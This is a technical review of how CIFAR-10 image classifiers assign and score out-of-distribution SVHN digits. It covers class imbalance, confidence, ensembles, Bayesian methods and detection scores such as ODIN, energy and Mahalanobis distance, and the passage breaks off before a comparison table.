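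Other networks also favoured a few classes. A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits labelled 52% of 60,000 SVHN images as 4s, although 4s are much less common among house numbers. A network trained on FashionMNIST clothing put 38% in one class and only 20 images in another. MNIST's ten classes do apply to house numbers, so a network can assign too many images to one class even when the correct class is available.

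### Variation by digit, seed and architecture

The CIFAR-10 counts come from one training run of a fairly weak AlexNet, not from the ResNet-34 with 95.58% accuracy that Nayak and colleagues also trained. A network with different random starting weights might put more digits in "bird" or "deer" instead. The shares might also differ somewhat on the test set, since Xiao and colleagues found that it probably contains more easy images than the training set. The table is good evidence that digits can gather in a few classes, but it doesn't give much reason to think that "cat" is usually the main one.

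In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) come close to filling this gap. They examined how networks rank all ten classes, not only which one comes first. For example, a network that labels an image as a cat might typically rank "dog" second and a vehicle last. They found a typical order for each class and trained a ResNet-18 to follow it on familiar images. Their detector penalises images whose logits depart from the order for their assigned class.

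They plot how well images follow these orders, with a separate row for each assigned class, and include SVHN among the datasets. The plot has values for all ten classes, so each class apparently received at least some digits. But each value is a proportion within one assigned class, so a row based on 20 digits would look much like one based on 10,000. The plot therefore can't confirm or contradict the AlexNet's tendency to label digits as cats.

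Determining whether a digit's shape affects its assigned class would require a ten-by-ten table of digits against assigned classes for several seeds and architectures. The standard test already produces the assigned classes, and SVHN supplies the digit labels. If most images went to the same class regardless of the digit, that would suggest the classifier was responding to the background or image quality. Shape would have to matter too if 1s and 8s usually went to different classes.

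### Similar imbalances in semi-supervised learning

Research on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones, offers more evidence that classifiers assign unfamiliar images mostly to a few classes. A common method is *pseudo-labelling*. A network trains on the labelled images, then labels the others. It discards labels whose confidence is below a threshold, trains on the rest, and repeats. If the unlabelled images include unfamiliar classes, some images from those classes pass the threshold and enter the training data with wrong labels.

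Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labelled images per class. The model's labels were spread evenly over the six classes for new animal images but unevenly for vehicles. This imbalance generally appeared across their five test settings, one of which used the SVHN digits 0 to 5 as known classes and 6 to 9 as unfamiliar ones.

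Han and colleagues see no reason to expect a classifier to spread unfamiliar images evenly across the classes. New images of the known classes come from the same source as the training images, which contain equal numbers of each class. Unfamiliar images have no such connection, so it would be a coincidence if their features matched each class equally often.

Han and colleagues measure imbalance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even distribution. By that measure, the AlexNet's counts for SVHN have an imbalance of 0.89 nats (ln 10 − 1.41). Han and colleagues' work supports the general pattern but not the choice of class, since they did not show digits to a network trained on objects.

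Repeated pseudo-labelling makes the imbalance worse. When all the unlabelled images came from unfamiliar classes, the final network put almost all unfamiliar test images into one known class, along with many images from the other known classes. Han and colleagues suggest that the labelled images help correct mistakes on known classes, while nothing corrects the labels of unfamiliar images. Adding SVHN to the AlexNet's unlabelled data could make the cat class grow in the same way, provided enough digits classified as cats passed the confidence threshold.

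### Information in the other nine probabilities

The distillation results suggest that the teacher's output on digits contains useful information beyond the assigned class. Nayak and colleagues trained a smaller AlexNet to match the teacher's probabilities on SVHN images. Without training on any CIFAR-10 images, this student classified 40.46% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. Adding variation to the training images, such as rotations, flips and noise, raised its accuracy to 72.33%. A student trained on CIFAR-10's own training images reached 81.78%.

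The student could hardly have learned this much from the assigned classes alone, since the teacher classified only 34 of the digits as "automobile" and 23 as "frog". The teacher's smaller probabilities must also vary from digit to digit in ways that partly reflect how it distinguishes objects.

Nayak and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the imbalance. When they added TinyImageNet photographs to the SVHN images until the assigned classes were roughly equal in size, accuracy without the added variation rose from 40.46% to 64.90%. Much of that gain probably came from the photographs, because an unbalanced set of TinyImageNet images alone gave 66.94%. Random noise contains no objects, so using it to fill the underrepresented classes is a cleaner test of balance. This raised accuracy to only 46.77%.

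### Average confidence on digits

Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.800 on SVHN and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, so it was slightly more confident about house numbers than about unfamiliar objects. Its confidence was still lower on digits than on CIFAR-10 images, since a network that classifies about 95% of those images correctly usually has a mean confidence at least that high on them.

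Other unfamiliar images get similar average confidences. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.72 on photographs of scenes and 0.77 on Gaussian noise. Yet the noise was easier to separate from objects, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.95 for the scenes. This can happen if the noise images all get similar, moderately high confidences while some scenes get very high ones.

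Confidence separates digits from objects about equally well across training runs of the same design. For an ordinary ResNet-18 tested on SVHN, Denipitiyage and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.915 (standard deviation 0.004) and an FPR95 of 25.8% (standard deviation 1.6 percentage points) over three seeds. When the largest logit was used as the score instead, FPR95 was 35.1% and varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. These figures don't show whether the same digits got high confidence in each run.

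Differences between networks are larger. With confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.859 for Ray's less accurate ResNet-18 and 0.939 for the WideResNet of Berger and colleagues. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reached 0.988 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took a version already trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 98.7%.

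The more accurate networks seem to separate digits better, but these comparisons don't show whether accuracy is the reason, because the transformer also differs from the others in its design and the amount of training data.

### Why a lower average leaves confident errors

The mean confidence can fall while many digits keep a confidence near 1, because the softmax compresses large differences between logits. Suppose nine of a digit's ten logits are equal and one is larger. The table gives the confidence and entropy of five hypothetical digits with evenly spaced gaps between the largest logit and the rest.

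| Lead of the largest logit | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 1.895 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.153 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.027 |

The mean confidence is 0.677, but two of the five digits have a confidence above 0.97. If the top class's lead over the other classes varies widely from digit to digit, the larger leads produce confidences clustered near 1 and the smaller leads produce lower, more varied ones.

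The mean alone puts only loose limits on the size of the confident group. Since confidence lies between 0.1 and 1, a mean of m implies that the share q of images with a confidence of at least t satisfies

(m − t) / (1 − t) ≤ q ≤ (m − 0.1) / (t − 0.1).

The lower limit applies only when m is greater than t. With Hein and colleagues' mean of 0.800, at least 60% of the digits have a confidence of 0.5 or more. Between 0% and 87.5% could have a confidence of 0.9 or more, and between 0% and 78.7% could have 0.99 or more. For example, all the digits might have a confidence of exactly 0.8, or three quarters might have 1.0 and the rest 0.2.

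The network that Hein and colleagues trained to have low confidence on smoothed noise had a mean confidence of only 0.263 on SVHN. By the same formula, up to 20% of the digits could still have a confidence of 0.9 or more. To know how often such a network makes highly confident errors, a user needs the distribution of confidences, or at least the share above a stated threshold.

A histogram of entropies shows the same group near zero. With ten classes, any prediction with an entropy below 0.325 nats has a confidence above 0.9, and any with a confidence above 0.9 has an entropy below 0.545 nats. Between these two entropies, confidence can be above or below 0.9, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. For a confidence of 0.99, the two thresholds are 0.056 and 0.078 nats.

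### What each summary number reveals

Published results usually summarize a classifier's confidence on digits and objects in one or two numbers. Each number depends on a different part of the two confidence distributions.

| Number | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on digits | The overall level | A large group of very confident digits |
| Share of digits above 0.9 or 0.99 | The size of that group | Whether objects get higher confidences still |
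| AUROC | How often an object has higher confidence than a digit | The confidences themselves |
| FPR95, objects positive | Digits above the confidence that 95% of objects exceed | How far above it they are |
| FPR95, digits positive | Objects below the confidence that 95% of digits stay under | How the other digits are distributed |

AUROC is the easiest of these to misread. If a classifier gave every object a confidence of 0.999 and every digit 0.99, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though it would assign every digit to a wrong class with near certainty. A threshold between the two values would reject all the digits, but a user who trusted any prediction above 0.9 would accept them all.

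FPR95 is more informative about confident errors. When digits are the positive class, the threshold is the confidence that 95% of digits fall below. Fort and colleagues use this convention and report an FPR95 of 4.03% for their transformer. Even with an AUROC of 0.988, the network therefore gives about 1,300 of the 26,032 test digits confidences at least as high as those of about 400 of the 10,000 test objects.

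Denipitiyage and colleagues define FPR95 with objects as the positive class, so their 25.8% would mean that about a quarter of the digits are accepted as objects. Because this convention is easy to confuse with the reverse when results are copied between benchmarks, the figure is safer for comparing methods within their table than for counting the digits that are classified confidently.

They also plot the network's confidence on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images under ordinary training and under their own method. Their method moved its confidence on the digits away from 1. FPR95 for this network, with confidence as the score, fell from 24.2% to about 15%.

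### Digits that look like objects

Some confident errors may have a visible cause. Fort and colleagues searched SVHN for the digits most similar to the training images of their transformer, using a version trained on CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10. They ranked the digits by Mahalanobis distance in the network's features, not by confidence, and matched each of the closest digits to the CIFAR-100 image with the most similar features.

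Several of the closest digits were 2s, 5s and 6s in a wiggly typeface, some with a plastic-like filling, and the network's features for them resembled its features for worms. Another, which had a deep blue background and little detail, resembled a cloud. Fort and colleagues show the digits beside their CIFAR-100 counterparts and call the mistakes "very plausible to a human".

These examples don't apply directly to the AlexNet's cat labels. CIFAR-10 has no class for worms or clouds, so a CIFAR-10 network would have to label the same digits differently. Fort and colleagues also chose extreme cases that resemble familiar images. A few digits on worm-like signs can look like worms, but it isn't plausible that more than half of all house numbers look like cats. Most of the AlexNet's labels probably depend on features that a person wouldn't see as a resemblance.

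Fort and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that compares images with written descriptions, so a user can choose its classes by typing their names. With only the ten CIFAR-10 names, it separated objects from digits with an AUROC of 0.969. When they added "number" as an eleventh label and used the total probability of the ten object names as the score, the AUROC rose to 0.9995. CLIP did not train on CIFAR-10, and choosing the extra label requires knowing what the unfamiliar images will show. But the result suggests that a digit can match one object class better than the other nine and still match it less well than a fitting description.

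A classifier can be highly confident on a digit that doesn't look even slightly like an object, because small deliberate changes to the image can restore high confidence. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) addresses this problem.

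## How ensembles and Bayesian networks respond to digits

Two networks trained on the same objects from different random starting weights may classify the same digit differently, one as a cat and the other as a bird, both with high confidence. A single network's prediction can't reveal this disagreement. Ensembles and Bayesian networks reveal it by averaging predictions from several sets of weights, which spreads the probability across classes when the predictions conflict.

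Trained networks can disagree much more often on digits than on objects. If two networks each classify 95% of the test objects correctly, they must agree on at least 90% of them, but nothing in their training requires them to agree on digits.

### What averaging does to entropy

Suppose three networks classify the same digit. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.91, another gives 0.91 to "bird", and the third gives 0.91 to "dog". Each gives 0.01 to every other class. The entropy of each prediction is 0.50 nats, so each network looks confident. When the predictions are averaged, "cat", "bird" and "dog" each get (0.91 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 0.31 and the other seven classes get 0.01 each, which raises the entropy to 1.41 nats.

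The *mutual information* between the class and the choice of network measures their disagreement. For M networks with predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ and average p̄, it is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾).

Here it is 1.41 − 0.50 = 0.91 nats. The table compares this case with three others.

| Predictions of the three networks | Average entropy of each | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Confidence of the average |
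|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.91 to the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Two agree, one gives 0.91 to another class | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Each gives 0.91 to a different class | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| All give 0.31 to the same three classes | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.31 |

The last two rows have the same average prediction, so their entropy and confidence are also the same. Their mutual information differs because the networks disagree in one case, while in the other their predictions are all equally uncertain. This disagreement is a form of *epistemic uncertainty*, which more training data could reduce. The uncertainty within each prediction is usually called *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the image itself.

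When an ensemble averages its networks' predictions, the entropy of the result is at least as high as the networks' average entropy, and higher wherever they disagree. This happens on CIFAR-10 objects as well as SVHN digits, so averaging improves detection only if the networks disagree more about the digits.

### Deep ensembles

Each member of a *deep ensemble* is trained from scratch, with different starting weights and a different order of training images. The ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities. Berger and colleagues found that ensembling WideResNets raised the AUROC of confidence on SVHN from 0.939 to 0.960, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (95.2% to 95.4%).

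*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger gain with ResNet-18s. An ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.980 and an accuracy of 95.1%, compared with 0.947 and 93.2% for a single network.

The main drawback of ensembles is that training and prediction time both grow in proportion to the number of members. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used ten members in their main experiments. They found that larger ensembles, of up to 50 members, did better still, but five were enough for most of the gain.

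Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 paper "Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" was an early large comparison of ensembles, dropout, variational Bayesian networks and other methods. They tested 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and on SVHN. To check whether ensembles do well simply because they have more weights, they also trained single networks with twice as many filters. On moderately and heavily corrupted images, these were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the smaller networks, so size alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage.

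Ovadia and colleagues examined the distributions of entropy and confidence on SVHN. The ensembles had high entropy on digits and remained accurate on objects, but *temperature scaling* produced the highest entropy on digits. This method divides a single network's logits by a constant and involves no averaging.

### Dropout and approximate Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of a single set of values. The distribution starts as a *prior* p(w), and the training data D turn it into a *posterior*,

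p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

A Bayesian network classifies an image by averaging predictions over the posterior, in practice using a limited number of samples. The posterior over millions of weights has no usable formula, so researchers approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian network with less computation than most other methods, and it requires only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this on at test time, so each pass through the network zeroes a different random selection, and the user averages the predictions from several passes.

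Mean-field variational inference trains a separate Gaussian distribution for each weight, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. Both then draw sets of weights from these distributions.

Rudner and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary ResNet-18s over ten seeds. The table also includes their own function-space method, explained below. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

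| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.2% | 0.043 | 0.947 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.0% | 0.040 | 0.921 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.040 | 0.924 |
| SWAG | 93.1% | 0.067 | 0.898 |
| Function-space, plain-colour images | 93.4% | 0.034 | 0.948 |
| Function-space, CIFAR-100 images | 93.6% | 0.026 | 0.981 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.1% | 0.019 | 0.980 |
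| Ensemble of function-space networks, plain-colour images | 95.2% | 0.013 | 0.992 |

Dropout, SWAG and mean-field inference all separated digits from objects less well than the single network. Berger and colleagues, however, found that dropout helped marginally. They trained all their networks with dropout, so their comparison isolates the effect of averaging at test time, whereas the dropout result in the table may also reflect changes in training.

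Dropout may help less than an ensemble because all its random versions use weights from one trained network. They share most of that network's features, so they are likely to repeat many of its mistakes. Mean-field inference and SWAG have a similar limitation because they draw their samples from around one solution.

### Sampling the posterior more accurately

These weak results could be due to the approximations or to the posterior itself. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, investigated this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method whose samples approach the true posterior if it runs long enough. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle:

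1. It gives the particle a random momentum.
2. It simulates the particle's motion in many small steps, each using the gradient of the loss on the whole training set.
3. It accepts or rejects the final position with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation.

A single sample can take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Izmailov and colleagues ran the method on 512 specialised processors and describe it as a research tool rather than a practical one. They used a 20-layer ResNet without batch normalisation or random changes to the training images.

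One study concludes that Bayesian networks can clearly outperform both ordinary training and deep ensembles, and are good at detecting out-of-distribution images. The same networks did surprisingly badly when familiar classes changed in appearance. Deep ensembles are often described as a non-Bayesian alternative, but their predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) than mean-field inference's were. A poor approximation could therefore explain at least part of mean-field inference's weak result on digits.

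The way predictions are computed from an approximate posterior also matters. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) uses a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss. It compares two ways of predicting from the same Gaussian. One draws weights and runs the full network with them. The other replaces the network by a linear function of its weights,

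f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w*) + J(x)(w − w*),

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and on the paper's other pairs, the linear version detected unfamiliar images best and the full network worst. A narrower Gaussian helped the full network but didn't close the gap. One likely reason is that the Gaussian describes the network well only near w*, so some of the drawn weights give poor predictions on objects as well as digits.

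### How many digits reach high entropy

*Stochastic-gradient* samplers are much cheaper than HMC because they estimate the gradient from small batches of images. The simplest kind, Langevin dynamics, changes the weights at each step by

w ← w − η ∇L(w) + √(2ητ) ξ,

where L is the loss, estimated from a batch and scaled up to the whole training set, η is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise. The temperature τ controls the amount of noise, and τ = 1 corresponds to the Bayesian posterior. The sampler saves the weights at intervals and averages their predictions.

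Deng (2021), in *Non-Convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, tested several samplers with momentum on 20-layer ResNets. The best one runs two chains, a hotter one that explores widely and a cooler one that supplies the samples, and occasionally swaps their weights. It also raises and lowers its step size in cycles. Noise in the estimated losses interferes with the swaps, so the sampler regularly computes the loss on the full training set and uses it to correct the estimates, a technique from *Accelerating Convergence of Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC via Variance Reduction* (2020). In one comparison, this correction increased the number of swaps from about five to about a hundred and added 40% to the training time.

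With this sampler, 77% of the 26,032 test digits had an entropy above 1.5 nats. The share was about 70% for two chains without the correction or the cycles, and about 67% for a single chain with cycles. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.9% with the best sampler and 94.1% with ordinary training.

Deng obtained the 77% after temperature scaling with a scale of 2. If this means dividing the logits by 2, as is usual, it makes the threshold much easier to reach. Assuming the other nine classes are equally probable, an entropy of 1.5 nats corresponds to a confidence of about 0.62, and halving the logits moves any prediction with an original confidence below about 0.96 past the threshold. Nearly 6,000 digits still fell below it.

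Scaling doesn't explain all of the best sampler's advantage, since that sampler also produced the most high-entropy predictions before scaling. But the samplers with cycles ran at a temperature of 0.001, which concentrates the samples around weights with low loss, so the samples don't come from the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found little need for such low temperatures and attribute their apparent benefit largely to training on randomly altered images.

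### Averaging or comparing logits

Averaging logits can give a different result from averaging probabilities. In the opening example, averaging the three networks' logits before applying the softmax gives each of the three favoured classes a probability of 0.22, and the entropy is 2.03 nats, compared with 1.41 when the probabilities are averaged. The softmax can also make differences between networks nearly disappear. If the same class's logit is 10 above the rest in one network and 20 above the rest in another, both networks give that class a probability of nearly 1, and mutual information is close to zero.

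*Logit Disagreement* (2025) compares mutual information with a score based on differences between sampled logits, using a Bayesian ResNet-34 and equal numbers of objects and digits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) bases its scores on the average logits. With at most 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST, Bayesian scores did better than the corresponding single-network scores. The advantage may be smaller with CIFAR-10's full 50,000 training images, which leave less uncertainty about the weights.

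### Priors that describe predictions

The usual prior over weights is a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes large weights unlikely but doesn't explicitly specify how a network should respond to digits. Whether networks drawn from the posterior give different predictions for a house number depends on how the architecture turns their weights into predictions. They could all fit the CIFAR-10 images and still assign a digit to the same wrong class.

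Rudner and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult to put useful knowledge into a weight prior. Their *function-space* method places the prior on the network's outputs and maximises

E[log p(y | f(X))] − KL(q_f ‖ p_f),

where X and y are the training images and labels. The first term rewards predictions that fit the labels. The second penalises the difference between the network's distribution over functions, q_f, and the prior's, p_f. Since no one can compute that difference over all possible images, they estimate it on sampled sets of *context images* and use the largest value. They choose a prior that is highly uncertain about these images, so training pushes the network towards uncertainty there and on similar images.

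The result depends heavily on the context images. With plain-colour images made from the training data, the AUROC on digits was 0.948, higher than mean-field inference's 0.921 but about the same as the single network's 0.947. Teaching the network to be uncertain about images with no detail didn't carry over to digits, even though digits have much less detail than objects.

With CIFAR-100 as the context set, the AUROC rose to 0.981, about the same as for the deep ensemble. This required training only one network, although classifying an image still involves averaging over samples. CIFAR-100 contains no house numbers, but it provides unfamiliar photographs that the ensemble never received, so the comparison reflects the value of both the function prior and the additional data. Rudner and colleagues also combined the two approaches in an ensemble with plain-colour context images, which reached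 0.992.

### Credal sets

One way to turn an ensemble's predictions into a credal set is to include every weighted average of them. For the three networks in the opening example, the highest entropy in this set is 1.41 nats, when the weights are equal, and the lowest is 0.50 nats, at each original prediction. The credal score is the difference between the two, 0.91 nats, which here equals the mutual information.

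The two scores differ when only a few networks disagree with the rest. If nine of ten networks give 0.91 to "cat" and one gives 0.91 to "bird", the mutual information is 0.26 nats but the credal score is 0.58. The credal score would be the same if five networks predicted each class. A single disagreeing network can therefore raise it sharply, which may help with digits but can also flag an object that one member misclassifies.

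In October 2026, Löhr and colleagues compared four ways of building credal sets from ten ResNet-18s. One used all weighted averages of the networks' predictions, and another used the lowest and highest probability for each class. The third trained its members to focus on different shares of the hardest images, and the fourth varied their starting weights and stopped training early. Their AUROCs on SVHN were all between 0.969 and 0.972, so the method made little difference.

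The Bayesian version reached only 0.892. It used ten Bayesian networks, each trained using a different mean-zero Gaussian prior, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0. For every image, it averaged 20 samples from each network and built the credal set from the ten averages. Disagreement among a network's 20 samples therefore widens the set only if it makes the averages differ. This and the quality of the approximate posteriors may have contributed to the low score. Training took more than twice as long as training the ensembles would, assuming the ensembles take ten times as long as a single network.

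The results also depend on the score used. A set can have wide probability ranges but a small entropy difference if all its predictions are fairly flat. When Löhr and colleagues used the average width of the ranges instead of the entropy difference, the Bayesian method's AUROC rose to 0.907, while those of the ensembles fell to between 0.955 and 0.960.

The paper's own method, CreWare, did best, but it doesn't average separately trained networks. It widens the set when few training images have similar features, so it has more in common with distance scores.

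### When all the members are wrong together

If all three networks in the opening example gave 0.91 to "cat", the average would still have an entropy of 0.50 nats and the mutual information would be zero. Adding more networks that make the same mistake wouldn't help. Members of an ensemble usually share their architecture and training images, so they may also learn the same misleading features. A network's bias toward one class can be strong, as with the AlexNet that labelled more than half of the digits as cats. If the bias comes from the training images rather than the random starting weights, an ensemble will reproduce it.

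An AUROC doesn't measure how often all the members choose the same wrong class, because a digit can also rank as familiar when only most of them do. Rudner and colleagues' ensemble still ranked the digit as more familiar than the object in 2.0% of object–digit pairs.

Agreement between members on unfamiliar images can be a much bigger problem with other datasets. Löhr and colleagues also trained networks on blood-cell images from BloodMNIST and tested them on breast ultrasound images. The ensemble-based credal sets had AUROCs between 0.024 and 0.043, so they almost always gave the blood cells higher uncertainty than the ultrasound images. The Bayesian version had an AUROC of 0.001. The members could have agreed on a confident label or on a flat prediction for the ultrasound images, since both give a small entropy difference.

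Löhr and colleagues also cite a more basic objection by Li and others, that Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty concerns which label an image should have, while OOD detection concerns whether the image comes from a different source. A CIFAR-10 network is built on the assumption that one of its ten labels is right. If it predicts "cat" for a digit under every plausible set of weights, the posterior has little uncertainty about the label, even though the digit is plainly out-of-distribution. A good AUROC on SVHN is then evidence that networks' predictions tend to differ on digits, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

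### Better uncertainty or a flatter output

Deng describes a uniform prediction as the ideal response to a digit, and by that standard higher entropy is always better. But a network can reach high entropy on digits by becoming less confident about everything. Dividing the logits by 2 raises the entropy from 0.345 to 1.615 nats for a digit whose leading logit is 5 above the rest, and from 0.004 to 0.345 nats for an object whose lead is 10. The division adds no information about either image. Temperature scaling, which gave the highest entropy on SVHN in Ovadia and colleagues' results, is a practical example.

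AUROC is a partial safeguard because it depends on the order of the scores, not their level. Temperature can change that order a little when the remaining probability is split differently among the other classes from one image to another. In tests by Berger and colleagues, temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC on digits from 0.939 to 0.951. In another experiment, on chest X-rays, they found that changing the temperature could make a detector badly overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident without changing its AUROC.

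Calibration on CIFAR-10 tests whether a network's confidence on objects is still reasonable. Researchers group the test objects by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. A network that is 95% accurate but has a mean confidence of 0.70 has an error of at least 0.25, however high its entropy on digits. Accuracy can't reveal this underconfidence, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can lower confidence without changing the assigned classes.

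Low calibration error isn't sufficient either. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always predicting how common each class is, which for CIFAR-10 means giving every class a probability of 0.1. Its confidence of 0.1 matches its 10% accuracy, and its entropy on digits is the maximum of 2.303 nats, but its AUROC is 0.5. The *Brier score* penalises such predictions. It is the average squared difference between the ten predicted probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The constant prediction scores 0.09 on every object, while a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.943 and the rest spread evenly scores about 0.0004.

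Rudner and colleagues' deep ensemble had higher accuracy than the single network, less than half the calibration error and a much higher AUROC on digits. Some flattening of the predictions may have helped calibration, because ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. But flattening alone probably wouldn't raise the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.980, so the members must also have disagreed more about digits than about most objects. SWAG had a higher calibration error and a lower AUROC than the single network.

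The evidence for Deng's samplers is less complete. The 77% figure covers only digits, and the same scale of 2 could leave one sampler well calibrated on objects and another underconfident. A fairer comparison would choose each sampler's scale on held-out objects, then report the entropies for both objects and digits. Even then, the confidences on digits might not be appropriate, since Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave low calibration error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but much higher error as the images became more corrupted.

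## Detection scores that separate digits from objects

An ensemble requires several trained networks, but most detectors work with one. *Post-hoc* scores use the outputs or features of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier without changing its weights, so its accuracy on objects stays the same. Other methods change how the network is trained. Confidence is the usual baseline for both kinds of method.

### ODIN

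Confidence barely changes once one logit is well ahead of the rest. ODIN (Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks) modifies confidence in two ways, with a small change to the image and a high softmax temperature:

1. Compute how the logarithm of the largest class probability changes with each pixel value.
2. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this probability: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln maxₖ pₖ(x)).
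3. Run the network on x̃, divide the logits by a temperature τ, and use the largest softmax probability as the score.

Berger and colleagues used τ = 1000 for CIFAR-10. At that temperature the exponentials in the softmax are almost linear, and the score is approximately

0.1 × (1 + (z_max − z̄) / τ),

where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ is the average of all ten. A lead of 5 gives 0.10045 and a lead of 10 gives 0.10090. These numbers are useless as probabilities, but they rank images by how far the top logit stands above the average, and they don't saturate.

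The change to the pixels has a different effect. For a small ε, the logarithm of the largest probability p rises by about

ε × Σᵢ |∂ ln p / ∂xᵢ|,

so the new confidence also depends on how sensitive the network is to the image. ODIN relies on the assumption that this rise is larger for objects than for digits. That is plausible if an animal photograph contains learned patterns that a small change can strengthen, while a digit contains few. Nothing guarantees it, however, and the best ε and τ can differ from one network or OOD dataset to another.

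### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the overall size of the logits. The energy of an image is

E(x) = −T ln(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z₁₀/T)),

usually with T = 1. Large logits give a low energy, and the detector treats images with high energy as out-of-distribution.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image, both classified by a WideResNet. The confidences were 1.0 for the object and 0.99 for the digit, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are connected by

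ln(confidence) = z_max + E(x).

This equation implies that the largest logit was about 7.10 for the digit and 11.19 for the object. Each was far enough above the other logits for the same image to make the softmax nearly certain. The difference in size between the two logits cancels out of softmax confidence but remains in the energy score. One would expect such a difference if digits lack familiar patterns and so produce weaker logits.

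A weakness of the same equation is that it can score an ambiguous digit as more familiar than one classified confidently. Suppose one digit has a single logit of 7 and nine of 0, and another has two logits of 7 and eight of 0. The second is more ambiguous, with a confidence of 0.50 compared with 0.99 for the first. Yet its energy is −7.70, compared with −7.01 for the first, and lower energy indicates a more familiar input.

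Liu and colleagues also argue that energy, unlike confidence, is aligned with the probability density of the images. The usual training loss doesn't ensure this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 3 to all ten logits of an image lowers the energy by 3 but leaves the loss unchanged. Energy separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones to the extent that the familiar ones happen to produce larger logits.

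Across the whole SVHN comparison, the energy score reduced the share of digits accepted from 48.5% to 35.6% when the threshold was set to accept 95% of objects. But it also slightly lowered the AUROC, from 0.919 to 0.910. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the energy score improved both measures.

### Mahalanobis distance

Logits contain only the information that the last layer uses to choose a class. A digit's features may be unusual in other ways, which a distance in feature space can detect. For the Mahalanobis distance, one runs the training images through the network, computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and scores a new feature vector f by

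M(x) = max_c [−(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)].

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, after adjusting for how much the features normally vary. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the class mean is (0, 0). An object at (2, 0.1) has a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5. A digit at (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.25 + 25 = 25.25, although it is much closer to the mean in ordinary distance, because objects hardly vary in the second feature. The score would flag the digit even if the classifier ignored this feature when choosing a label.

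The Mahalanobis method models each class as a Gaussian and gives all ten the same covariance matrix Σ. If the classes have irregular shapes, some objects lie far from every class mean, and some digits may lie inside the region the Gaussians cover. Σ is also hard to estimate when there are many features, because inverting it magnifies errors in directions with little variation.

### Comparing the scores on one network

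Berger and colleagues compared these scores on the same WideResNet 28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the basic number of filters. They trained it for up to 200 passes through the data with a dropout rate of 0.3, set aside a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images for tuning, and tested on both full test sets. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

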